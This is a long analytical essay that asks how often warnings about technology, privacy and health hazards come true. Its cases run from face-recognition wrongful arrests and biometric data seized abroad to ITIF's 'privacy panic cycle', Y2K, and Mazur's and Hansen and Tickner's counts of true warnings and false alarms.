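In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had matched his licence photo with a security video of a different Black man, and he spent a night in jail. Nijeer Parks had earlier spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after a similar mistake.

The *Washington Post* counted eight such arrests in the United States in January 2025. By June 2026 there were more than a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Several cases from the past two years have led to lawsuits or press investigations:

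- **Angela Lipps.** US Marshals arrested the Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026).
- **Trevis Williams.** New York police arrested him in April 2025 for a crime committed by a man about eight inches shorter. His phone's location data put him miles away at the time.
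- **Robert Dillon.** Florida police arrested him in August 2024 over an incident at a McDonald's to which, he says, he had no connection. Common Dreams quotes his complaint that people still approach him about the case, and that he no longer feels comfortable being friendly to children.
- **Alain Vizcay Osorio.** Kentucky police arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

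In Osorio's case, the police department's policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest. Officers sometimes seek corroboration by putting the matched photo in a line-up and asking a witness to choose. But the software selected that person for resembling the culprit, so the witness may well choose the same person, and that choice adds very little evidence.

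The warning about false matches was right, even though face recognition has become much more accurate. A dozen known wrongful arrests is a small number for a country whose police make millions of arrests a year, but the true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition. Nobody knows how many arrests have followed from these searches, so nobody can calculate what share were wrong.

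In a February 2001 article that Nguyen quotes, the biometrics analyst John Woodward dismissed the danger, arguing that the risk of an incorrect match was no greater than with traditional methods such as comparing mug shots. Eyewitnesses also make many mistakes, but no witness could search ten million photos for the closest lookalike, and Lipps lived more than a thousand miles from the crime. Woodward's comparison remains unproven without error rates for both methods.

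### What police and immigration officers do now

American police mostly use face recognition after a crime, to identify someone in a photo or video. But for about two years, New Orleans police received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, until the *Washington Post* exposed the arrangement in 2025. The alerts had led to dozens of arrests. Tampa had tried to do much the same, but its system couldn't find people.

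In 2025 US immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets them photograph someone on the street and search government databases containing about 200 million images. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said officials had told him that they could trust a match over a birth certificate. In Oregon, officers scanned one woman twice and got two different names, neither of them hers. If Thompson's account is correct, the agency has given up the main safeguard against wrongful arrests, which is to treat a match only as a lead.

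### Records that reached an enemy

Some of the gravest warnings were about who might later control a database. In 2007 American forces in Iraq were collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from hundreds of thousands of people. EPIC, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International warned the US defence secretary in a letter that a future government could use the records for reprisals. An American officer working on the project told *Wired* that the database would become "a hit list" in the wrong hands.

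The United States built similar systems in Afghanistan, where the Taliban took power in August 2021. *The Intercept* reported that the Taliban had seized some of the handheld devices American troops used to scan people. The group also took over ministries that held personnel files. According to *MIT Technology Review*, one payroll system had records on about half a million soldiers and police officers, including the names of tribal elders who had vouched for them. It is not clear how much of this the Taliban could read.

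The devices were insecure. In 2022, German researchers bought one on eBay for $68 and found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on its memory card.

The exposure of such data in 2021 is well documented, but there is much less evidence that the Taliban used it to cause the harm critics predicted. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023, but it did not establish that the killers had used biometric records to find them. The Taliban could also have used paper files or asked neighbours. The most direct report of harm is from 2016, when survivors of a kidnapping in Kunduz told the broadcaster TOLOnews that Taliban fighters had used a fingerprint device to look for members of the security forces among bus passengers.

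The Rohingya refugees who fled Myanmar's army in 2017 faced a similar danger. In Bangladesh, the UN refugee agency and the government registered them and issued the identity cards they needed to get aid. In November 2018 refugees protested against the cards, partly because they feared their details would reach Myanmar.

In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with photographs, thumbprints and other information, so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. The organisation said that 23 of the 24 refugees it interviewed had not been told about this use. The UN agency replied that its staff had explained it and asked for consent.

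Some refugees went into hiding when they learned that Myanmar had approved their return. The protesters were right about who would get the data, and the fear this caused was itself a harm. But there is no well-documented case of Bangladesh forcing someone back because of the list, or of Myanmar using it to harm a relative who had stayed behind.

### The fingerprint reader in the iPhone

Apple put a fingerprint reader, Touch ID, in the iPhone 5s in September 2013, three months after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance began. People claimed online that Apple would build a central database of its customers' prints and that the National Security Agency would have access to it. In a more careful letter to Apple, Senator Al Franken asked whether anyone could extract the prints from a phone. He pointed out that people can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint, so a thief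 could impersonate them for the rest of their lives.

No central store of Touch ID prints is known to exist. The phone converts a print into a mathematical description and keeps it in a separate part of its processor that the rest of the phone cannot read, and Apple does not receive a copy. An app that requests a fingerprint check receives only the result, match or no match. The phone compares a finger with only a few stored prints, so it avoids the errors of a large search. Apple put the chance that a random stranger's finger would match at 1 in 50,000. Keeping sensitive data on the phone later protected users of some contact-tracing apps in the same way.

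This design prevented the harm, but the warnings of September 2013 did not lead to the design, because Apple had already finished the phone. The claim about a central store was therefore a false alarm about this product. Older warnings about fingerprint databases may have influenced Apple's engineers, and if so, those warnings deserve some of the credit.

The fear of mass identity theft was tested in 2015, when the US government's personnel office admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. No wave of fraud using those prints has followed. As with the stolen credit files at Equifax, the number of exposed records doesn't measure how many people suffered a loss. The hackers were probably working for Chinese intelligence, which would have had little interest in stealing money.

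Stolen prints were also difficult to use. A member of Germany's Chaos Computer Club did fool Touch ID two days after the iPhone 5s went on sale, using a fake finger made from a photographed fingerprint. But a thief needed the victim's phone as well as the print, and had only five attempts before the phone required a passcode. A file of five million fingerprints is therefore of little use to a criminal who would also have to steal each person's phone.

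India's national identity system, Aadhaar, has a different design, which keeps the fingerprints of more than a billion people in a central database. Many Indians can withdraw cash from a local agent by giving their identity number and the name of their bank and pressing a finger on a reader. Criminals found prints and identity numbers on property documents, made silicone copies of the prints and emptied people's accounts. Police in several states have arrested gangs for this. The system has also given many villagers who live far from a branch access to banking, and the frauds are a small share of its transactions.

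The Indian frauds suggest that Franken had identified a real danger and that the design of phones averted much of it. The comparison is imperfect because India's banks and criminals differ from America's in many other ways. The 5.6 million stolen prints remain usable for as long as their owners live, so Franken's warning could still come true if a future payment system accepted a fingerprint alone.

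## Alarms about information technology that critics call panics

Some critics think most alarms about privacy end like the one about the iPhone's fingerprint reader. In their account, people fear a new technology before they understand it, campaigners and journalists exaggerate the danger, and a few years later nearly everyone uses the technology without worrying. If that is the usual pattern, a new warning deserves little weight until somebody has been hurt.

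### The case against alarm

Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, set out this view in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. Threat inflation, a term from the study of foreign policy, means making a danger sound larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would.

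One of Thierer's examples is the argument that violent video games make children violent, so we should not let children play them. He objects that the evidence may be weak, that something else in a child's life may explain the violence, that children react differently to the same game, and that parents have options short of a ban.

He also describes an alarm that was discredited within days. In November 2011 a blogger reported that Russian hackers had disabled a pump at a water utility in Springfield, Illinois. A state intelligence centre issued a report on the intrusion, the *Washington Post* covered it, and a congressman called it a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated reason.

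Thierer thinks alarms about technology spread because companies use them to sell protection, researchers to win grants, and politicians to look concerned. He wants people to learn to cope with new technology through education and experience, and opposes precautionary bans.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, described a similar pattern as a "privacy panic cycle" with four stages in *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015):

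1. **Trusting Beginnings.** Few people use the technology, and few worry about it.
2. **Rising Panic.** Privacy campaigners raise the alarm, and journalists and politicians spread it until fear reaches its peak.
3. **Deflating Fears.** People use the technology, see its benefits and worry less.
4. **Moving On.** The vast majority no longer believe the warnings.

Daniel Castro, who wrote the underlying report with Alan McQuinn, argued at its launch that governments should step in when harm is clear rather than legislate against hypothetical harms. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) records that the panellists wanted more caution about government uses of technology. ITIF later applied the same cycle to generative AI in *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023).

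Orben also criticizes technology panics, but mainly for their effect on research. In her account, the public starts to worry about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start over because they have no shared theory to build on. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead.

Her first example is from 1941, when the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Psychologists later asked similar questions about comics, television, video games and social media. They usually began by assuming that a technology affected all children alike, and only gradually asked which children it affected and what those children were watching or reading.

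Orben thinks strict precaution would hold back useful technology, but she also cites David Collingridge's argument that a technology is hard to control by the time its harms are obvious. His argument is a serious objection to Castro's advice to wait for clear harm.

### Evidence about fear and evidence about harm

Thierer and Orben both rely on historical examples. Thierer chose cases in which people seemed to have exaggerated, so we can't use his list, or *Late lessons from early warnings*, to estimate how often alarms are false.

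In its account of radio tags in shops, ITIF's *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) also presents a count of articles about the tags and privacy between 2000 and 2015. Such a count measures how interested journalists were, not whether anyone misused the tags.

ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) compared opinion polls. In 2004, 52% of Americans worried about how much information supermarkets collected. In 2016, 32% found it unacceptable to use a loyalty card in exchange for savings. But someone can worry about a shop's records and still think a discount is worth it, so the difference may not show that opinions changed. ITIF acknowledged that polls with different methods are hard to compare.

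It also noted that people accepted familiar technologies, such as workplace cameras, more readily than newer ones. Fears may fade with familiarity, or people may reject some products, which then disappear and leave only the tolerated ones to ask about. Google stopped selling the first version of Glass, its camera-equipped glasses, in 2015. ITIF itself reported that seven in ten consumers said they would not use them because of privacy concerns.

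ITIF has a financial interest in this debate. Its *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, several phone companies and a car industry association. The list doesn't show who paid for the 2015 report. The funding is a good reason to check ITIF's claims against what happened, but it doesn't make them wrong, and campaign groups can also raise money from alarm.

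### Sorting the examples

| Alarm | What people feared | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable cameras, from 1888 | Photographs taken and used without consent | Both became common | Hit |
| Radio crime dramas, 1941 | Addiction and ill health in children | The worry faded, with no clear sign of lasting damage | Probably a false alarm |
| Comics, 1954 | Juvenile delinquency | Legislators restricted comics, but youth aggression continued | Probably a false alarm |
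| Caller ID, around 1990 | Violent men tracing women; companies collecting numbers | Callers got a way to hide their numbers; some marketers built profiles | Open on violence, hit on marketing |
| Radio tags in shops, 2003 | Secret tracking of customers | Tags became common, but this kind of tracking did not | False alarm |
| Gmail, 2004 | Google scanning private emails to choose adverts | It did so until 2017, with little sign of further injury to users | Depends on whether scanning is a harm |
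| Phone location data, 2011 | Companies recording and misusing people's movements | Carriers and brokers sold them | Hit |

Critics and sceptics can agree on the facts of the Gmail case and still disagree about whether the alarm was justified, because they differ on what counts as harm. Thierer points out that about 425 million people were using Gmail by mid-2012. That shows they thought the free service was worth having, but someone who considers the scanning itself an invasion of privacy would say it harmed all of them. Thierer recognised this difficulty in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), where he objected that ITIF had not said what would count as a serious privacy harm and admitted that he hadn't done enough to specify this himself.

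Thierer's dismissal of the 2011 alarm about phones has held up poorly. Critics had attacked Apple and Google for keeping location data from phones. Thierer called the concerns "greatly overblown," arguing that phones needed some of this data to work, that nobody was sharing it, and that users could always turn tracking off. Even if he was right about that data, mobile carriers were selling customers' locations until 2019, and a customer could not stop a carrier from knowing roughly where a working phone was.

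#### Portable cameras

Many early fears about the camera were reasonable, though it is often cited as an example of a foolish panic because most people now carry one. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* describes a whiskey advertisement that used a photograph of Elizabeth Peck without her consent. The advertisement gave her another name and presented her as a nurse who recommended the whiskey, although she was not a nurse and did not drink alcohol.

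Misuse of people's photographs helped change the law. In 1903, New York banned using a person's name or picture in advertising without consent, after a flour company had printed a young woman's portrait on thousands of posters. People got used to cameras partly because they had gained some protection against such misuse.

#### Caller ID

Caller ID, which shows people the number of the person calling, reached New Jersey in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller’s Phone Number* described the fight over its spread. California had banned the service unless customers could block it, and New York's regulators had refused to let one company offer it without a total blocking option.

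The most serious warning was that "unrestricted" Caller ID could reveal where women who had left violent partners lived. A woman might still have to phone the man about their children, and he could look up the number on his display in a reverse telephone directory to find her address. The Alaska State Legislature published this warning along with a report that at least 37 states had dealt with the issue.

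The California Public Utilities Commission (1992) approved Caller ID on condition that callers could choose free blocking. The Federal Communications Commission then overrode the state's stricter rules. Under the national standard, callers had to dial *67 before each call they wanted to keep private, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Caller ID*. California had wanted automatic blocking for unlisted numbers but lost its last appeal in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Unlisted Lines Won’t Get Automatic Caller ID Block*.

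Blocking plausibly protected some women by hiding the number that the warning was about, but it worked only if the caller remembered to use it every time. To show that it prevented serious violence, we would need to compare attacks in places that had both Caller ID and blocking with attacks in places that had only Caller ID. Without that comparison, we don't know whether it did. Sceptics can't count the warning about Caller ID as a false alarm either, because regulators gave critics much of what they had asked for.

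Caller ID blocking did not affect a related system, Automatic Number Identification, which gives businesses the numbers of people who call their toll-free lines. Vice's *How Caller ID Predicted Our Current Privacy and Robocall Nightmare* describes marketers who matched these numbers to databases and built profiles of the callers.

#### Radio tags in shops

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a small chip with an antenna. It uses the energy of a reader's radio signal to send back an identification number. Unlike a barcode, the tag can give each item of clothing its own number, and a reader can scan it through a bag. Critics feared that shops would link these numbers to customers and then recognise people by their clothes wherever they went.

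In 2003, protests by the campaign group CASPIAN ended the clothing company Benetton's trial of radio-frequency identification tags, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification*. CASPIAN also protested against a "smart shelf" at a Walmart in Massachusetts. Some people compared the tags to the biblical mark of the beast. Thierer notes that several states considered privacy bills but none passed.

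The protests delayed the tags but did not stop them, so they probably aren't what averted the harm. Large clothing chains such as Zara and Uniqlo now put tags on most of what they sell, mainly to track stock. There is no good evidence that shops routinely use them to follow customers. Critics were right that companies would want to track people, but phones are a much better tool for it. A tag is readable only from a few metres away and often hangs on a label that the customer cuts off, whereas a phone reports its position from almost anywhere.

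### One score for every Chinese citizen

A later alarm, about China's plans to score its citizens, supports the sceptics better than most of their own examples. From about 2015, foreign newspapers and politicians warned that by 2020 China would give every citizen a single score based on debts, shopping, friends and political opinions. The score would determine who could travel, borrow money or get a good job. In October 2018 Mike Pence, the US vice-president, described it as an Orwellian system for "controlling virtually every facet of human life".

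There was a real plan behind these reports. In 2014 the Chinese government published an outline for a "social credit system", to be in place by 2020. But researchers who read the regulations, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee of the German research institute MERICS, found no national score for citizens. Much of the system concerned whether companies obeyed regulations. Foreign reports had combined several separate things:

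- **A private score.** Sesame Credit, run by an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, was voluntary and worked partly as a loyalty scheme.
- **Local trials.** In the city of Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them through conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences. Most cities had nothing comparable.
- **Blacklists.** Courts and government agencies listed people and companies that had broken particular rules. The best-known list was of people who had failed to obey a court judgment, often by not paying a debt.

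The blacklists had serious effects. Officials reported blocking 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets in 2018, though one person could account for many of them. The journalist Liu Hu could not buy a plane ticket after losing a defamation case. Some local governments also punished people for trivial misconduct, and in December 2020 the central government told them that penalties needed a basis in law.

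The prediction of one score for everyone by 2020 was a false alarm rather than an averted harm, because the 2014 plan had never included such a score. The broader warning, that the state would use social credit to punish people, was a partial hit. It was right about the government and about travel bans, but wrong about how the system worked and how many people it would affect. China does use surveillance harmfully, including face recognition against Uyghurs, but that is a different system.

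### What the year-2000 repairs can show

In *Techno Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (Technology Liberation Front, 2011), Thierer also counted the year-2000 computer bug as a minor panic. Outcomes can be compared in this case because some countries and organisations spent heavily on repairs and others did very little.

The consultancy Gartner estimated that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion on fixing the Y2K bug. The United States, with under 5% of the world's population, spent about $100 billion, between a sixth and a third of that total. Citigroup alone expected to spend about $950 million. Italy, South Korea and Russia did much less to prepare than the United States and had no serious breakdowns, though there are no equally good estimates of what they spent.

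Preparation also varied within the United States. In September 1999 only 28% of American schools had finished repairing their most important systems, and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses did nothing to prepare. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer trouble, which was roughly normal. If the bug had been as dangerous to schools and small firms as the warnings suggested, many should have been in difficulty that week.

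In January 2000, a Y2K bug that programmers had missed caused a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to start miscalculating mothers' ages when screening for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed until May. By then 154 women had received incorrect results, and some who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition. Successful repairs elsewhere must have prevented some harm of this kind.

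The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, partly because the records of faults abroad are so poor and partly because organisations faced different risks. Those that depended most on old, specially written software had the most to lose, so they spent the most. A bank that spent heavily and a corner shop that spent nothing could both have made sensible decisions. Many low spenders also benefited from other people's work. A school in Italy that bought new computers in 1998 got software that programmers elsewhere had already corrected, so it paid nothing towards year-2000 repairs.

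We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the $100 billion was worth spending. For that, we would need to know which faults could have been fixed after they appeared. A fault that delays an invoice can be fixed later, but one that produces a wrong medical result may do harm before anyone notices it.

### Why fading worry is weak evidence

Castro and McQuinn's argument depends on the assumption that if people stopped worrying, the danger was not real. But people may stop worrying about a real danger because a law or a design change protected them, as with Caller ID. They may also decide that the benefits are worth the harm, or feel that they can do nothing about it.

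Thierer suggests that panics pass because technology moves on, new fears crowd out old ones, journalists and elites lose interest, or people learn to accommodate the change. All four explanations are plausible, but each could happen whether or not the technology had harmed anyone.

ITIF also gives too little credit to the warnings themselves. Henwood (2015) replied in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post for New Zealand's privacy commissioner, that alarms help shape safer products and better laws. Henwood's example was a demonstration where researchers hacked a Jeep, after years of unheeded warnings.

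This reply has limits too, because if every alarm that came to nothing counts as a success for the people who raised it, no alarm can be false. Henwood would need to show what each warning changed, which would be difficult for radio tags in shops. Persistent worry is not evidence of harm either, since people can fear something harmless for decades.

### ITIF's forecast, eleven years later

The 2015 report placed several technologies of the time on the panic cycle. According to Henwood, it put face recognition and behavioural advertising (adverts chosen from records of what people do online) near the peak of fear, with fear of drones, wearable devices and connected household devices still rising. Thierer's review adds connected cars. Since the cycle always ends in acceptance, this amounted to a forecast that fear of all these technologies would fade and that most of the feared harms would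 not happen.

ITIF gave no dates in that forecast. In 2016 it predicted more specifically that Pew would find less concern about smart thermostats, in-car monitoring and new social media platforms if it repeated its survey "in a few years".

| Technology | Has the fear faded by 2026? | Have serious harms happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | No | Yes: wrongful arrests |
| Behavioural advertising | No | Yes: brokers sold people's movements |
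| Connected cars | No | Yes: insurers used driving data to set premiums |
| Household devices | Partly | Yes: staff and hackers watched private videos |
| Drones | No | Disputed |
| Wearable devices | Yes for fitness trackers, no for camera glasses | A few cases |

The best evidence on fear is indirect. In 2023 Pew found that 81% of American adults were concerned about how companies used the data they collected. Concern about the government's use of data had risen from 64% in 2019 to 71%. These questions were general and didn't repeat the 2016 survey, so they can't show whether worry about thermostats changed. They do suggest that Americans as a whole still worry about how their data is used.

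Warnings about household devices have a mixed record. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's camera company, of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. Hackers had also broken into Ring cameras and used them to harass people in their homes. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Smart thermostats have caused no comparable scandal.

The evidence on drones gives some support both to those who raised alarms and to the critics who called them panics. Brookings' *Police Surveillance and Facial Recognition* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security flew drones and helicopters over protests in at least 15 cities in 2020, which some people would call a harm and others ordinary policing. In late 2024, thousands of people in New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious drones at night. Federal agencies concluded that the sightings were mostly lawful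 drones, ordinary aircraft and stars, so this alarm was largely false. But it came nine years after ITIF predicted that such fears would fade. EPIC's *Mass Hysteria Over Drones Flying in the Night Sky* attributes some of the anxiety to the aviation regulator's failure to deal fully with privacy.

Fitness trackers fit ITIF's cycle best. Millions of people wear them and few seem to worry, although in 2018 a map published by the exercise app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases where soldiers had gone running. Camera glasses fit the cycle badly, because what many people had feared about Google Glass later proved possible. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face search engine and showed that they could identify strangers in public.

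By the five-part rule, ITIF was wrong about the harms of the two technologies it had placed nearest the peak, and about connected cars. It was right that people would keep buying and using most of these products, but their widespread use also made many of the harms possible.

Castro did better with a narrower prediction. In March 2012 Google introduced a privacy policy that let it combine a user's data from its different services. Castro (2012), in *The Google Doomsday Sayer Charlatans*, compared the policy's critics to a preacher who had predicted the end of the world, and forecast that users would "not suffer massive privacy harms". Regulators in France and Spain later fined Google over the policy, but there is no good evidence that it caused massive harm. His forecast was correct, though he never said how much harm would have counted as massive.

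## Counts of true and false health and environmental warnings

Researchers have come closest to an unbiased count of true and false warnings in health and the environment, where they studied hazards such as pesticides, food additives and radiation. Lists of disasters or panics can't show how often warnings come true, because their cases were chosen by outcome. No comparable unbiased count seems to exist for credit files, location data or face recognition.

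Health hazards are easier to count than misuses of data because they depend less on what people choose to do. If a chemical causes cancer at a given dose, it does so regardless of who sells it, and scientists can test it on animals or compare exposed and unexposed people. Misuse of data requires someone with a motive and an opportunity, and both can change when the law changes or computing gets cheaper. For example, driving licence photos were of little use for identifying strangers until police acquired software that could search them. Even an accurate base rate for warnings about chemicals could be badly wrong for warnings about deliberate misuse.

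### Thirty-one warnings, checked decades later

In 1977 Edward Lawless published *Technology and Social Shock*, a collection of more than 40 case studies of public alarm about technology. He meant them to be a representative sample of the technical worries then in the news. Each described the events that raised the alarm, the main people involved and what governments or companies did about it.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used this collection in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) to find out which alarms had been justified. He dropped the cases that involved no serious threat to health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. That left 31 American warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects including birth control pills, the sweetener cyclamate, nerve gas disposal and injuries on synthetic turf. Of these, 18 proved valid and 13 did not, according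 to Resources' review of the book.

The share of true warnings was therefore 58%. This is a better estimate than any list of disasters or panics can give, because Lawless chose the cases before anyone knew how many would prove true. But there were only 31 warnings, so if we treat them as a random sample, the share among all such warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

The sample also leaves out warnings that never became major news stories, and it includes some about harms that had already begun, which are easier to get right than predictions. For example, the 1948 smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, had already killed about 20 people when it became national news. If five of the 18 true warnings were of this kind, excluding them would leave 13 true warnings out of 26, or 50%.

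Mazur generally judged whether a warning was true by the current position of established bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. A few dissenting scientists did not make a case undecided, because someone who looks hard enough can find an expert to defend almost any of the 31 warnings. Mazur relied on what regulators did when the scientific answer was unknown. For example, nobody knew whether very low doses of X-rays were harmful, but almost all regulators agreed that people should avoid unnecessary exposure, so Mazur counted the early warnings about unnecessary X-rays as true.

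That was generous, because regulators can be cautious about a risk that does not exist. But removing two such cases from the true warnings would make little difference to the total, leaving 16 out of 29, or 55%.

### How the true warnings differed

Mazur wanted to know whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. The clearest difference was in who first gave the story to a journalist. Mazur looked for scientists with doctorates or medical degrees who worked at recognised research institutions and published in recognised, usually peer-reviewed, journals. Their warnings were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Since no group can be right more than 100% of the time, the officials and campaigners must have been right less than half the time.

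In one case, scientists warned against the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to check whether shoes fitted, because they already knew that high doses of radiation cause cancer. In another, the early warnings about adding fluoride to drinking water came from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the supply. Most experts now consider fluoridation harmless.

This result follows partly from the method. Mazur used the scientific establishment both to identify reliable sources and to decide, 30 to 50 years later, which warnings had been right. If established scientists shared a blind spot, a campaigner without it would count as both unreliable and wrong. The gap gave scientists time to change their minds, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

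Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats. A plausible explanation is that journalists who know their readers are worried about chemicals will report weaker claims about the next chemical.

Warnings that sources or journalists had worked unusually hard to publicise were true about as often as those with routine coverage, although Mazur had expected exaggerated coverage to be a sign of a false alarm. Critics of technology panics tend to doubt heavily publicised warnings, and this finding counts against that. The comparison leaves out warnings that got no coverage, because Lawless collected only alarms that had made the news. A reviewer for the magazine *Choice* pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true.

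The most famous warning of the period broke both of Mazur's successful rules. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) argued that the insecticide DDT was killing wildlife and could cause cancer in people. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. The warning was not isolated either. According to Resources, readers remembered a recent false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide. Anyone who applied the rules mechanically in 1962 would have given little weight to a warning that helped create the modern environmental movement.

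Mazur derived these rules from 31 cases and tested them on the same cases, so they still need to be tested on other warnings. With so few cases, reclassifying three or four could considerably change the size of the differences.

### Two volumes of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* reports are much better known than Mazur's book, but they can't show how often warnings prove correct, because the editors chose cases that had ended badly. The second volume, published in 2013, has 750 pages and adds 20 case studies to the original collection, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. Its subjects include mercury poisoning from industry and fertility problems caused by pesticides, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *more late lessons from early warnings*.

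To balance these cases, the second volume also includes the chapter on false alarms by Hansen and Tickner.

### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

The chapter builds on an article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched for cases that someone had described as needless regulation, and interviewed academics, industry representatives, campaigners and think tank staff. They found 88 such cases. The largest source was a book of "unfounded health scares" by Lieberman and Kwon, which the chapter cites, alone or with other sources, for 28 of them.

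A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that there was no risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as action, but deciding to fund more research did not.

For each case, the researchers looked first for a recent review by an international body such as the World Health Organization. If there was none, they used reviews by national agencies or, failing that, articles in scientific journals. When expert panels disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive. They made an exception if they found an explanation for the disagreement that most scientists in the field accepted.

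The chapter lists its verdict on every case. Adding them up gives these totals:

| Category | Why cases went into it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones and brain cancer | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | Governments took no action | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
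| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one danger and overlooked another | Hair dyes and certain cancers | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| Regulatory false positive | The case passed both tests | Saccharin | 4 |

Acid rain is a fair example of a real risk. A government assessment in 1996 found that it harmed sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude in the eastern states. Two earlier books had claimed that it did little or no damage to American forests.

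Some other cases could have been classified differently. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power under "too narrow a definition of risk", arguing that people who called the fear of accidents exaggerated had overlooked radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. But high cost is not a health risk. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the case could count as an unregulated alarm, since the United States had stopped building nuclear plants without a formal ban.

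A warning can be useful without leading to a ban, as it was with nitrites. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks this reaction, such as a vitamin C salt. Within about a year of the start of monitoring, inspectors could no longer confirm the cancer-causing substances in more than a small fraction of bacon. Lieberman and Kwon called the episode one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. Hansen and Tickner later saw it as sensible management of two real risks, which fits the facts better.

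### The four that passed

The most expensive of the four accepted false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms, but the programme went ahead.

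About 40 million of the country's 200 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme that December. Doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the rest. The programme cost the authorities more than $120 million, and the federal government later paid another $83 million in compensation.

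The vaccinations almost certainly did not avert an epidemic, because four-fifths of Americans never got the vaccine and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

The other three cases were less dramatic. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, although reviews found the food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

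Hansen and Tickner argue that officials had good reasons for their decisions at the time. Nobody in 1977 could have known that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats does not apply to humans. Mazur also distinguishes between a warning that turns out to be false and one that was foolish to make. This distinction matters for judging the people involved, but a regulator who wants to know how often warnings mislead needs to count reasonable mistakes as well as foolish ones.

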